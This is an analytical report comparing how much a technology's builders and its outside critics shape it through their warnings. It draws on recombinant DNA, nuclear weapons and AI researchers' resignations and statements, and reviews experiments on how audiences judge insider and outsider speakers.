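# Do warnings from a technology's own builders change its course more than outside criticism?

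## Who counts as a builder, and what counts as changing a technology's course

People who build a technology sometimes warn the public against it. Biologists did so over recombinant DNA, physicists over nuclear weapons, virologists over experiments on dangerous pathogens and, most recently, researchers over artificial intelligence. Campaigners, residents and elected officials have opposed the same technologies from outside, through protests, lawsuits and votes. The question is whether the builders' warnings or the outside opposition did more to change what happened next, and why.

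Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining segments from different organisms in a test tube. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) warned that microbes with transplanted genes might be hazardous to people or other forms of life. Nuclear weapons release the energy of splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Governments built them for war, at first in secret, and still control them. Gain-of-function research here means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Its defenders hope to learn how outbreaks might arise, and its critics fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could start one. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence. It has uses across the economy, and a few companies build most of the strongest systems. Some of its builders fear that people could lose control of it.

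Warnings from builders and from outside critics are difficult to compare, partly because people move between the two groups. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct.

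Insiders and outsiders also tend to act at about the same time. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued its first guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which grew out of the biologists' own alarm. The same day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled their city hall for a public hearing on whether the research was safe.

Nobody can observe the course a technology would otherwise have taken. Giugni (1998) illustrates this problem in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on what social movements achieve. In 1995 Greenpeace called a boycott of Shell over its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Sales fell within days and Shell gave up the plan. Even in this seemingly easy case, Giugni writes, one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, caused Shell to back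 down.

### Four kinds of speaker

A builder, or insider, is someone who is doing, directing or funding the work that creates the technology when they give the warning. A former builder did that work and has left it, often to speak out. An expert outsider is a scientist who can judge the technology but does not build it. An outside critic is a campaigner, resident, litigant, official or other member of the public who neither builds the technology nor works in its field.

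George Wald shows why expert outsiders need their own category. Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize, opposed recombinant DNA work at his own university. He would ordinarily be called an insider, and he worked in the same building as some of the people he was arguing with. But he did not do, direct or fund the research, so he counts here as an expert outsider. His opponents did not treat him as one of their own either. Time's *Doomsday* includes him among the critics whom James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called "kooks" and "incompetents".

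Wald's case also shows how an outsider's argument can rest on a builder's. In his half of a public debate, printed in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (Wald, 1976), he asked listeners why they should dismiss the hazards as bad dreams when the molecular biologists themselves "blew the whistle" three years before. If his campaign changed anything, the builders' earlier warning contributed to that change. Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge was further removed from the research. At the hearing he had called, recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the Harvard delegation that most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople, and asked the delegates to spell out their abbreviations. He was an outside critic but, unlike most, had a vote on the city council.

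Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, is harder to classify. He worked part-time at Google for a decade and left in 2023. According to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, he said he left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he did not want to attack Google. By the definition above, he became a former builder the day he left, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* still presented him as one of the "insiders in the AI research community". The distinction matters more as time passes. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported that he joined those calls in September 2026, more than three years after leaving Google. By then he was no longer at risk of being fired by Google, but he also couldn't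 claim to know the newest systems from the inside, even if audiences may still have seen him as an insider.

A chief executive who asks for regulation is plainly a builder, since he directs the work and raises the money for it. In 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed an international oversight body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes. Unlike others who give warnings, a chief executive can order his company to change what it builds, so his public request and his company's conduct are separate pieces of evidence and can conflict. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published what the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, describes as a plan to keep building.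 Amodei's position makes this a builder's warning, but it doesn't show whether he gave up anything by making it.

Much of the existing literature defines these categories differently. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counts researchers, engineers and graduate students as members of that community, along with campaigners and staff of non-governmental organisations. This definition is reasonable for studying a movement whose members work closely together, but it cannot be used to compare builders with outside critics, because any success of the "AI community" may belong to employees who refused to do a piece of work or to campaigners who never wrote code.

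### Attention, rules and what gets built

In this report, a warning changes a technology's course if it makes regulation (binding rules), funding (money granted or withheld) or norms (what practitioners accept as proper conduct) different from what they would otherwise have been. Together these shape the technology's trajectory, which is what people build, how fast, under which rules and with whose money. Attention alone does not count as a change in course, even when it is as wide as that given to Coxon's posts, which reached 100 million people according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

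Sociologists have a practical reason for treating attention separately from its results. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) divides lawmaking into four stages: setting the agenda, settling the content of a bill, passing it and carrying it out. In the studies it reviews, protest is most influential at the first stage. A campaign can therefore get legislators to hold hearings without influencing what they later enact or whether anyone obeys it.

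The three outcomes often occur together. The NIH guidelines of 1976 were binding rules, but they governed only NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. They therefore worked through funding and did not cover companies spending their own money. NIH also hoped to make the guidelines a norm, and its director, Donald Fredrickson, planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their safety measures in any recombinant DNA work they published. A moratorium, a temporary stop to a defined kind of work, can be a norm, as when biologists asked one another in 1974 to hold off certain experiments, or a regulation, as when the Cambridge council voted for a pause two years later.

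A written rule may change very little in the laboratory. Wald believed that many of the NIH guidelines could not be enforced. For example, every level of containment required insect control, but the fifty-year-old building where he worked was full of small red ants that nobody had managed to get rid of. *Current Opinion* (1976), from the activist group Science for the People, complained that the Cambridge moratorium stopped only the experiments that NIH placed in its two strictest containment classes. The recombinant DNA work already going on at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) continued.

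A rule can speed up the work it restricts. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who co-founded the drug company Biogen, recalls in GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that Cambridge's settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty" and made the city the right place for the company. This is a founder's recollection after half a century, but if he is right, the regulation that outside critics won also helped the industry settle in Cambridge. Whether the episode counts as restraining the technology therefore depends on whether one counts rules or companies.

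### Four ways to attribute a change

According to Amenta and colleagues, a researcher who claims that a movement had an effect must show that the result "would not have appeared in the absence of the movement". The same demanding standard suits warnings. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a warning meets it, and each falls short in a different way.

The first is the order of events. Political scientists call the careful version process-tracing, in which the researcher follows each step from a group's demand, through its access to officials and their response, to the final decision. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the example of a study of European industrialists and the Single European Act, the treaty that prepared the European single market. The study based its argument on the industrialists' access to leaders, the appearance of their ideas in the decisions,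 and the timing of both.

Timing alone cannot separate the influence of people who act at the same time, as happened on 23 June 1976. How much influence each group appears to have also depends on where the history begins. A chronology in NIH's files opens with a scientific meeting in June 1973, whose participants voted to send a letter of concern to the National Academy of Sciences, so everything after that looks like a response to scientists. A history that started with the Cambridge hearing would give the mayor a much larger part. Dür describes two further sources of error, which probably distort the comparison in opposite directions. Builders do much of their persuading in private, which leaves few traces, so a researcher may mistake missing evidence for missing influence. Officials may also give way in advance to avoid a fight, as the European Commission probably does with farmers, so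 outsiders can win without visibly doing anything.

A second test is to check what decision-makers themselves recorded. The NIH release of June 1976 is good evidence of this kind. In it, Fredrickson traced the guidelines to the scientists' call of 1974 and the conference they held at Asilomar, California, in 1975. He also noted that the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, and that he had consulted people representing law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The release is therefore evidence that the builders started the process, but it doesn't show who made the rules stricter.

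Officials have reasons to understate outside influence in their accounts of a decision. Dür quotes an earlier survey that contrasts lobby groups, which advertise their impact, with officials, who make "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Asking the participants afterwards does not settle who had influence either. In Dür's work on European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, and business lobbyists said the same of the campaign groups.

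The third test, called preference attainment, compares what people asked for with what officials enacted. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, sees interest-group research converging on this test after decades with tens of rival definitions of influence. Dür describes one version, which places all positions on a line. If *a* is what a group wants, *s* is the government's starting position and *f* is its final one, the group's score is |*a* − *s*| − |*a* − *f*|, or how much closer the government ended up to what the group wanted.

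An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. On a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), a government moves from 2 to 4. Scientists had asked for 4 and campaigners for 10. If the measure is closeness to the result, the scientists got all they asked for and the campaigners fell six points short. By the formula, both groups score 2, because the government moved two points towards each of their positions. Outside critics often ask for a ban, so comparing demands with results tends to make them look weak even where they applied most of the pressure. Neither measure shows which group caused the movement.

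The match is most persuasive when it concerns a detail that only one side wanted. According to a note by the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge's rules went beyond the NIH guidelines by requiring that laboratory technicians sit on safety committees and that workers receive specific training. Cambridge cannot have copied those additions from the federal text, but a historian would still need to find out who proposed them before crediting a particular person.

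A match between what a group wanted and what happened can also be luck. Amenta and colleagues cite a study of US affirmative action rules in which Asian American, Latino and American Indian groups gained benefits that their organisations had hardly sought, while white ethnic groups sought them and failed. Conversely, a group that lost may still have had influence, because it may have held back an opposing lobby and prevented an outcome it would have liked even less.

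The last test is to compare similar cases, such as a technology whose builders warned without a public movement forming and one where builders and the public both spoke up. This comes closest to showing what would have happened otherwise, but the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections, which are that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Hatz answers that such differences can be instructive because they may explain why a measure worked once and would not work again. That is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but a weaker one for causal claims, because every difference between two cases is another possible explanation for their different results.

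Dür recommends combining methods because tracing events tends to understate influence, while matching demands to results tends to overstate it. No one, including Dür, has a rule for cases where the two disagree. Attributing influence to a speaker is reasonably safe when several of the tests agree on that speaker, but it is a guess when only the order of events supports it.

### Which warnings people remember

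All four tests depend on which cases are chosen. Amenta and colleagues examined 45 articles, published between 2001 and 2009, that covered 54 movements or movement organisations. Thirty-one of the 54 belonged to five of the largest American movement families. For the three most prominent families (labour, African American civil rights and feminism), 3 of 24 analyses (12.5%) found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 (43%) for all the others. Large movements may well be more powerful, which would explain part of the gap, but anyone who read only about the famous ones would overestimate the influence of protest.

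Warnings from builders raise the same problem, probably in a worse form. Recombinant DNA is a standard example because scientists called for a pause and got one. Nobody keeps a list of the times an engineer or a biologist raised an alarm and colleagues ignored it. Failed campaigns from outside more often leave a public record, such as a lost vote or a dismissed lawsuit. A count of known cases will therefore tend to overstate builders' influence relative to outsiders'. But it can also miss some of the builders' successes, since a builder who quietly persuades a laboratory to drop an experiment may leave no record.

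## Why the speaker's position might matter

Researchers disagree about how a builder's warning affects a technology, often while describing the same event. Much of the debate concerns the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar. This debate has produced three theses, each with different implications for other technologies.

### Credibility, pre-emption or combination

The credibility thesis holds that builders' warnings are decisive because builders know the technology and face consequences for speaking. Builders themselves tend to favour it. Berg and Singer (1995), both biologists who had taken part in the original warning, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that Asilomar had opened an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts the consequences of Paul Berg's decision to voice concern about his own work,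 which included a pause in research, threats of regulation and a public outcry. He later faced the question of whether he regretted it. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, concede that recent accidents and rules seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but argue from the history of the first NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible.

The pre-emption thesis is that builders act mainly to prevent stricter outside control. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the dispute over genetic engineering was settled by social interests, including governments, corporations and scientists, rather than by solving the technical problems. Sheldon Krimsky's social history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) belongs to the same critical literature. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, writes that calls for more public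 participation frightened biologists into organising Asilomar, where they recast the problem as one that only biologists could credibly discuss. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes self-regulation as a consistently successful tactic against early legislation.

According to the combination thesis, neither builders' warnings nor outside criticism has much effect alone. Builders supply the knowledge and a workable proposal, and outsiders supply the pressure that makes officials or companies accept it. Few scholars make this argument explicitly about technology. Green comes close, despite his view of Asilomar, when he credits the most notable improvements in digital technology to collective action by activists, tech workers, journalists and scholars.

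Under both the credibility and pre-emption theses, builders have great influence, but the theses differ on whether it tightens or loosens restraints on the technology. That depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that builders write guidelines of strictness 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Without them, a legislature would pass a law of strictness 8 with probability *p* and otherwise do nothing. The expected strictness would then be 8*p*, so the guidelines restrain the technology on average only if *p* is below one half.

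A critic who says that builders pre-empted a strict law has to show that such a law was likely. That is difficult where the public first learned of the hazard from the builders, because without their warning the probability of a strict law might have been close to zero. The critic's argument is stronger once outsiders have organised for themselves.

### What a costly warning conveys

The argument for believing builders' warnings is that they are statements against interest, claims that harm the speaker if listeners believe them. Listeners infer that the speaker would probably not make such a claim unless he thought it true. Courts apply similar reasoning when they admit second-hand accounts of a person saying something damaging to himself.

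Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the inference exact. If *D* means that the danger is real and *W* means that the speaker warns, then

P(*D* | *W*) = P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*W* | not *D*) P(not *D*)].

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that 100 of 1,000 technologies are seriously dangerous, so the probability of danger before anyone speaks is 10%. A builder who would lose by speaking warns with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.04 if it is not. Builders then give 40 true warnings and 36 false ones, so a listener who hears one should put the probability of danger at 40/76, or about 53%. An outside critic warns more readily, with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. The critic catches 80 of the 100 dangerous technologies but also raises 360 false alarms, so a listener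 who hears the critic's warning should put the probability at only 80/440, or about 18%.

Suppose the builder gains from alarm, perhaps because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one, and so issues a warning in 20% of the cases where there is no danger. False alarms rise from 36 to 180, and the chance that a builder's warning is correct also falls to about 18%. The builder knows as much as before, but listeners can no longer tell whether it is warning them because it sees a danger or because it wants to promote its product.

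| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder who loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.04 | 53% | 6% |
| Outside critic | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 4% |
| Builder who gains from alarm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 18% | 8% |
| Builder who fears reprisal | 0.1 | 0.01 | 53% | 9% |

A warning's force depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. That ratio is 10 for the builder who loses by speaking and 2 for the outside critic. The prospect of loss therefore makes a warning more persuasive only if it deters false alarms proportionally more than true ones. In the last row, a greater loss makes the builder four times less likely to speak whether or not the danger is real, so a warning from that builder is no more persuasive than before.

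It has also made silence less reassuring. The probability of danger falls from 10% to about 6% when the builder in the first row says nothing, but it barely changes when the frightened builder is silent. Employers can deliberately produce this kind of silence, from which outsiders learn very little about the danger. Green recounts that Google expanded its review of research papers on sensitive topics and told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" about its technology.

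Colleagues' silence matters even more when one person in a group speaks. Suppose ten builders judge the danger independently, and one warns while nine say nothing. With the probabilities in the first row, the nine silences outweigh the warning, and the chance of danger falls to about 1.6%. If all ten fear reprisal as in the last row, the chance is about 32%. Real colleagues share data, employers and contracts, so neither figure describes an actual laboratory. But anyone interpreting a lone warning should ask how free the others were to speak.

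It is also hard to tell whether a speaker sacrificed anything by giving a warning. One scientist called Asilomar a display of "self denial", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). That account is by one of four non-scientists who took part, whose role was to tell the biologists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. If that threat persuaded them, their restraint was partly self-protection. The biologists gave up experiments they wanted to do, but they may have expected to lose more by carrying on.

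### What builders can do besides persuade

A listener may believe a warning without acting on it. But builders can influence what happens in ways other than being believed. Political scientists have most studied one of these, having expertise that officials lack. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, calls a group with such expertise an epistemic community, which he defines as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for valid knowledge, and a policy aim.

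In Haas's account, officials facing an unfamiliar problem may not know their own interests, let alone how to pursue them. A crisis or shock disrupts their habits, and they turn to specialists, who explain causes, identify options and sometimes take posts in the agencies that carry out the policy. News coverage of the specialists' own findings can be the shock. On this account, a builder's warning leads officials to seek advice and also identifies people who can give it.

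Haas writes that epistemic communities, unlike interest groups, would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Among builders, university biologists with no product to sell may come close to this description, but founders with shares in their companies have a reason to stay in the debate whatever the evidence shows.

The theory also has less support than its popularity suggests. Haas himself reports that earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy found at best a slight and temporary influence. He adds that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, spread the blame if it fails, or put off a decision. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases, which is a poor basis for comparing scientists with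 anyone else.

Cross nevertheless identified conditions that favour expert influence, and Belfield applies them to AI researchers. Experts are more likely to have influence when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they act early or in a technical phase of policymaking. It also helps if the issue concerns technical systems with respected data, and if the experts are more united than their competitors.

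Unity may be the hardest of these to keep. Haas observes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the matter. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give the example of nanotechnology. A public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley entrenched a caricature of the field and, they argue, deprived its researchers of a chance to promote responsible development together. They warn that policymakers who see a divided community may treat it as a set of interest groups.

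Builders can also withhold their labour, and those who direct or fund the work can stop it. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet". Belfield measures bargaining power by how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and how well it can bear its own losses. In 2020 he judged AI researchers strong on this measure. They were scarce, and AI specialists with little or no experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

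Green is more pessimistic. He notes that executives can hide the full scope of a project from the engineers working on it, and that those who find out and protest often resign or lose their positions while the company carries on. The two views are compatible if engineers' power is collective, because a company that can replace one engineer cannot easily replace a large share of a scarce workforce.

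The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) contrasts two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or country. Exit means leaving, and voice means speaking up to put things right. Loyalty can persuade people to stay and speak up. In cases such as Nigeria's railways and public schools, exit failed to bring improvement and left voice "fatally weakened", because the most quality-conscious customers or most valuable members had gone. By the same logic, a laboratory whose most worried researchers resign keeps the ones least likely to object.

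A researcher who resigns with a public warning combines exit and voice. Hirschman noticed something similar in the hippies, whose withdrawal from society was so spectacular that he thought it closer to voice than the quiet departures of earlier American settlers were. Outsiders hear the researcher's warning, but the researcher loses any vote in internal decisions.

Hirschman first assumed that speaking up, which he called voice, usually required some sacrifice and that leaving, or exit, usually required none. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that this assumption fit normal times, but that the protests after the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him that it didn't always hold. People sometimes value speaking out for its own sake. When they do, more of them will speak, but each warning will be weaker evidence of danger.

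### What outsiders can do without being believed

Outside critics depend less on credibility. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter can explain the technology, and a court can enforce a procedural duty without deciding how dangerous the technology is. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, did not need the agreement of the crops' developers to act. After US officials approved the crops, activists sued to make the officials comply with existing requirements such as environmental impact statements, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Opponents elsewhere destroyed research plots and boycotted the products, and some countries restricted imports of American crops.

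Laboratories and factories also need a site, so local residents have some power over a technology even if its builders live elsewhere. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* reported that numerous cities and towns likely to host recombinant DNA research had joined the debate about controlling it. A local refusal may just move the work to another town. It changes the technology's overall course only if suitable sites are scarce, delay is expensive or other places copy the refusal.

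Outsiders can make a wider range of demands because they don't work for the company building the technology. According to Green, company ethics programmes tend to treat the technology as inevitable and focus on how to build it better. A campaigner can also question whether anyone should build it at all. But this freedom makes outsiders' warnings less credible, since people who risk little by raising an alarm will raise more false ones.

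An extreme demand can also change how officials see a moderate one. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines such effects as how radical groups' actions help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of moderate groups. Radicals might help moderates by making them look reasonable, or by making officials fear the consequences of refusing the moderates' demands. They harm moderates when the public blames the whole movement for what its radicals do.

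Haines developed the idea from the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he found that radicalism had on balance helped the movement win, despite some backlash. Part of his argument, as Chenoweth and Schock (2017) summarise it, is that Black Power militancy and urban riots increased support and funding for moderate organisations. A reviewer in *Southern Changes* noted that the laws of the period met long-standing demands of the moderate groups, but found it unclear how Haines chose which organisations to include. A different selection could change which groups count as radical and how much the moderates appear to have gained.

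Applied to technology, the theory suggests that builders asking for safety rules do better when outsiders are demanding a ban. Measuring influence by preference attainment could then overstate the builders' influence. But builders can also be the radicals, because Haines defines radicalism by how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's aims, language and tactics. A builder who calls for shutting down an industry may be more radical than a town council that asks for an inspection.

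### Objections to builders as messengers

The most common objection is that builders' warnings can be hype. A warning that a product might overthrow governments also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may hear only that part. Critics called the AI statements of 2023 hype for this reason. Alarm can attract money. Green notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman created OpenAI to reduce the "existential threat" from AI, with more than $1 billion in donations from technology executives and companies.

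However, a motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false. In the numerical example, the builder who gained from alarm was still as informative as the outsider. A warning is better judged by what the speaker asks for than by its tone. A company risks little by talking about distant catastrophe. Hype alone would not explain its support for a binding limit on its next product, because it could lose a great deal from such a limit.

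Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious problem because it can occur even when the warning is sincere. Builders who raise an alarm are well placed to write the response, and they may prefer rules that they already meet and smaller rivals cannot afford.

People have judged builders' involvement in the European Commission's expert group on AI very differently. Belfield counts the 52-member group among the AI community's achievements, since a commissioner had strongly indicated that EU regulation would draw on its work. Green recounts a different story from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the group. By Metzinger's account, the group had four ethicists and was dominated by industry representatives. His task was to draft "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, and industry representatives eventually had them removed.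 These accounts can both be true, because a group may influence the law a great deal even after its most powerful members have narrowed what it proposes. Evidence that the group had influence therefore doesn't show that it was free of industry capture.

Builders may also turn a political question into a technical one without meaning to, by describing the risks they understand best. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 focused on organisms escaping from laboratories. Issues in Science and Technology criticizes the meeting for leaving out ethics, biological weapons and the deliberate release of modified organisms, and sees later conflicts over modified crops as the public reopening questions the scientists had excluded. On this view, opponents of a technology often understand it well enough but disagree with experts about how to live with it.

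The narrow approach has an advantage, since officials can write and enforce a rule about laboratory containment far more easily than one about what scientific progress is for. That would explain why experts do better on issues with technical systems and respected data. But the same narrowing lets experts decide which options officials consider, and Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". The narrow approach may also do harm later. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that scientific self-regulation can secure autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust.

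### Five predictions

Each of these arguments implies something that experiments, statistics or history could contradict.

1. If cost makes a warning credible, audiences should believe an insider with something to lose more than an outsider who makes the same claim. The advantage should shrink when they learn that the insider profits from alarm.
2. If builders' knowledge and sacrifice are enough, their warnings should have changed rules, funding or norms even where no public movement existed. A series of well-informed warnings that officials heard and ignored would count against the credibility thesis.
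3. If builders mainly pre-empt outside control, their own rules should appear when legislation threatens, cover only the hazards they regard as technical, and loosen once the threat has passed. Builders who keep costly limits without such a threat, or who lobby for binding law, would be evidence against this.
4. If the two kinds of alarm work only together, the largest changes should come where builders and outsiders both pressed for them, with builders' ideas in the text of the rules and outsiders' pressure in their timing. A major change won by either group alone would contradict the thesis.
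5. If builders' power depends on unity and scarce labour, collective refusals by people who stay should change more than individual resignations, and public splits among experts should reduce their influence. A lone resignation that led directly to a new rule would be a clear exception.

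## Experiments on how audiences judge insiders and outsiders

Of the five predictions, the easiest to test is that audiences believe an insider with something to lose more than they believe an outsider, because an experimenter can keep the message the same and change only the speaker. If the experimenter randomly assigns readers to each version, a difference in responses too large to be chance must come from the speaker's identity. Historical warnings don't allow this comparison, because builders and outside critics seldom make the same claim in the same words to the same people.

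### Employees and activists outside the same headquarters

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Ninova-Solovykh, Wahl and Einwiller (2025) compared how audiences judge insiders and outsiders who protest against a company. In February 2024, they recruited 303 American adults online and asked them to imagine being regular customers of DailyGoods, an invented retailer with more than 190,000 employees. Each participant read one of four versions of a text about a protest over climate policy outside the company's headquarters. The protesters were either "employees" or "activists", and their tone was either aggressive or peaceful. In the aggressive versions, they shouted "DailyGoods, shame on you!" and insisted that the company must become carbon-neutral by 2030. In the peaceful versions, they called "DailyGoods, care more!" and suggested that it should.

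After the researchers removed people who had rushed or left answers blank, 279 participants remained. Of these, 225 correctly recalled who had protested, 16 named the wrong group, and 38 were unsure or answered "various groups". Participants rated the legitimacy of the protesters, their own attitude to DailyGoods, and how likely they were to speak badly of it. The table gives the main results as standardised coefficients, meaning the number of standard deviations an outcome changes when its predictor rises by one standard deviation. The researchers coded employees as 1 and activists as 2, and an aggressive tone as 1 and a peaceful tone as 2.

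| Predictor | Outcome | Coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists rather than employees | Legitimacy | −0.45 | < .001 |
| Peaceful rather than aggressive tone | Legitimacy | −0.18 | .17 |
| Interaction of speaker and tone | Legitimacy | 0.43 | .02 |
| Seeing climate change as a serious problem | Legitimacy | 0.58 | < .001 |
| Legitimacy | Favourable attitude to the company | −0.42 | < .001 |
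| Legitimacy | Intention to speak badly of it | 0.14 | .05 |
| Favourable attitude to the company | Intention to speak badly of it | −0.49 | < .001 |

Employees had more legitimacy than activists, and aggressive activists had the least of the four groups. Because of the interaction, the −0.45 in the first row is not the average gap between the two kinds of speaker. But the coefficients allow a rough estimate of the gap for each tone. Suppose that the four groups were the same size and that the interaction term is the product of the two codes. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for the speaker code and about 1.09 for the product, so the employees' advantage in legitimacy is

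0.45/0.5 − *t* × 0.43/1.09

standard deviations, where *t* is 1 for an aggressive tone and 2 for a peaceful one. This comes to about 0.5 when both groups shout and only 0.1 when both are polite. The same arithmetic implies that tone made almost no difference for employees but cost activists about 0.4, which matches the pattern the researchers describe.

Ninova-Solovykh and her co-authors conclude that employees have the advantage whatever their rhetoric. The estimate suggests only that hostile rhetoric hurt activists but not employees. The researchers explain this difference by arguing that hostility triggers a stereotype of activists as militant, which people don't apply to employees. They also mention employees' inside knowledge, their loyalty to the company and the risk to their jobs. But they did not vary any of these separately, so the experiment can't show that the personal risk of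 speaking made employees more persuasive.

The study also did not measure belief. Its legitimacy score is based on two statements, that the participant supported the protesters' action and that the measures they took were appropriate. A high score means that people backed the protest, which they could do without learning anything new about the company's emissions. The employees in the story revealed no inside information. By contrast, a biologist or an AI researcher who warns of an unfamiliar danger is asking listeners to accept a claim they can't check.

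People who considered the protesters legitimate liked DailyGoods less, and people who liked it less were more willing to speak badly of it. The direct link from legitimacy to speaking badly of the company (*p* = .05) fell just short of Ninova-Solovykh and colleagues' threshold for significance. By the estimate above, an aggressive protest by employees would lower attitudes to the company by about 0.2 standard deviations more than the same protest by activists (0.5 × 0.42). Participants' existing views on climate change mattered at least as much as who was protesting.

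### Speakers who argue against their own side

Older experiments isolate the effect of taking a side that listeners don't expect, as builders do when they warn about their own technology and the DailyGoods protesters largely did not. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested a speaker whose interest was obvious. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts that a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Criminals have no special reputation for honesty, so his persuasiveness must have come from arguing against his own interest.

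Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken took this further in 1978 by separating two reasons for distrusting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their design. Subjects read about a small town whose main employer could either overhaul its waste disposal, at some financial risk, or make gradual changes and risk permanently polluting a river. The researchers described the problem so that subjects began with neutral opinions. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some subjects learned that he had ties to industry, and others that he had ties to environmental interests. His audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and tourism-dependent businessmen.

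When the lawyer had an environmental background, subjects suspected a knowledge bias, meaning that they thought he was sincere but that his past had distorted his view of the facts. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they suspected a reporting bias, meaning that he might not believe his own speech, and they rated him insincere. Either suspicion made him less persuasive. He changed more minds when he defended the river despite having industrial ties, or defended it in front of company workers, because subjects could find no explanation for his position except the evidence.

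Audiences can therefore think outside critics honest and still discount what they say. An environmentalist who warns about a factory, for example, confirms what listeners expected of an environmentalist. A researcher who warns about his own laboratory's work defies expectation on both counts, at least if the audience assumes that he would rather defend it. A chief executive who describes his product's frightening power to investors may instead confirm a reporting bias, since investors might want to hear it. The experiment thus supports, though only by analogy, the second half of the prediction, that an insider's advantage should shrink when alarm looks profitable.

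Wood lists nine earlier studies, including the one with the criminal, in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest, expert or impartial and persuaded more people, but the predicted effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who confirmed expectations lost a little credibility but persuaded as many people as a speaker about whom listeners had no expectations. The gap between surprising and predictable speakers may therefore exist partly because surprise makes a speaker more persuasive, without predictability making one less so. Wood also suspected that surprise would stop working when a message was very far from a listener's own opinion, because the listener would no longer accept the facts as a plausible reason for it. The river experiment couldn't test this because its subjects started out neutral. If Wood was right, a builder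 who says that his technology could kill everyone may gain less from being an insider than one who asks for better laboratory safety.

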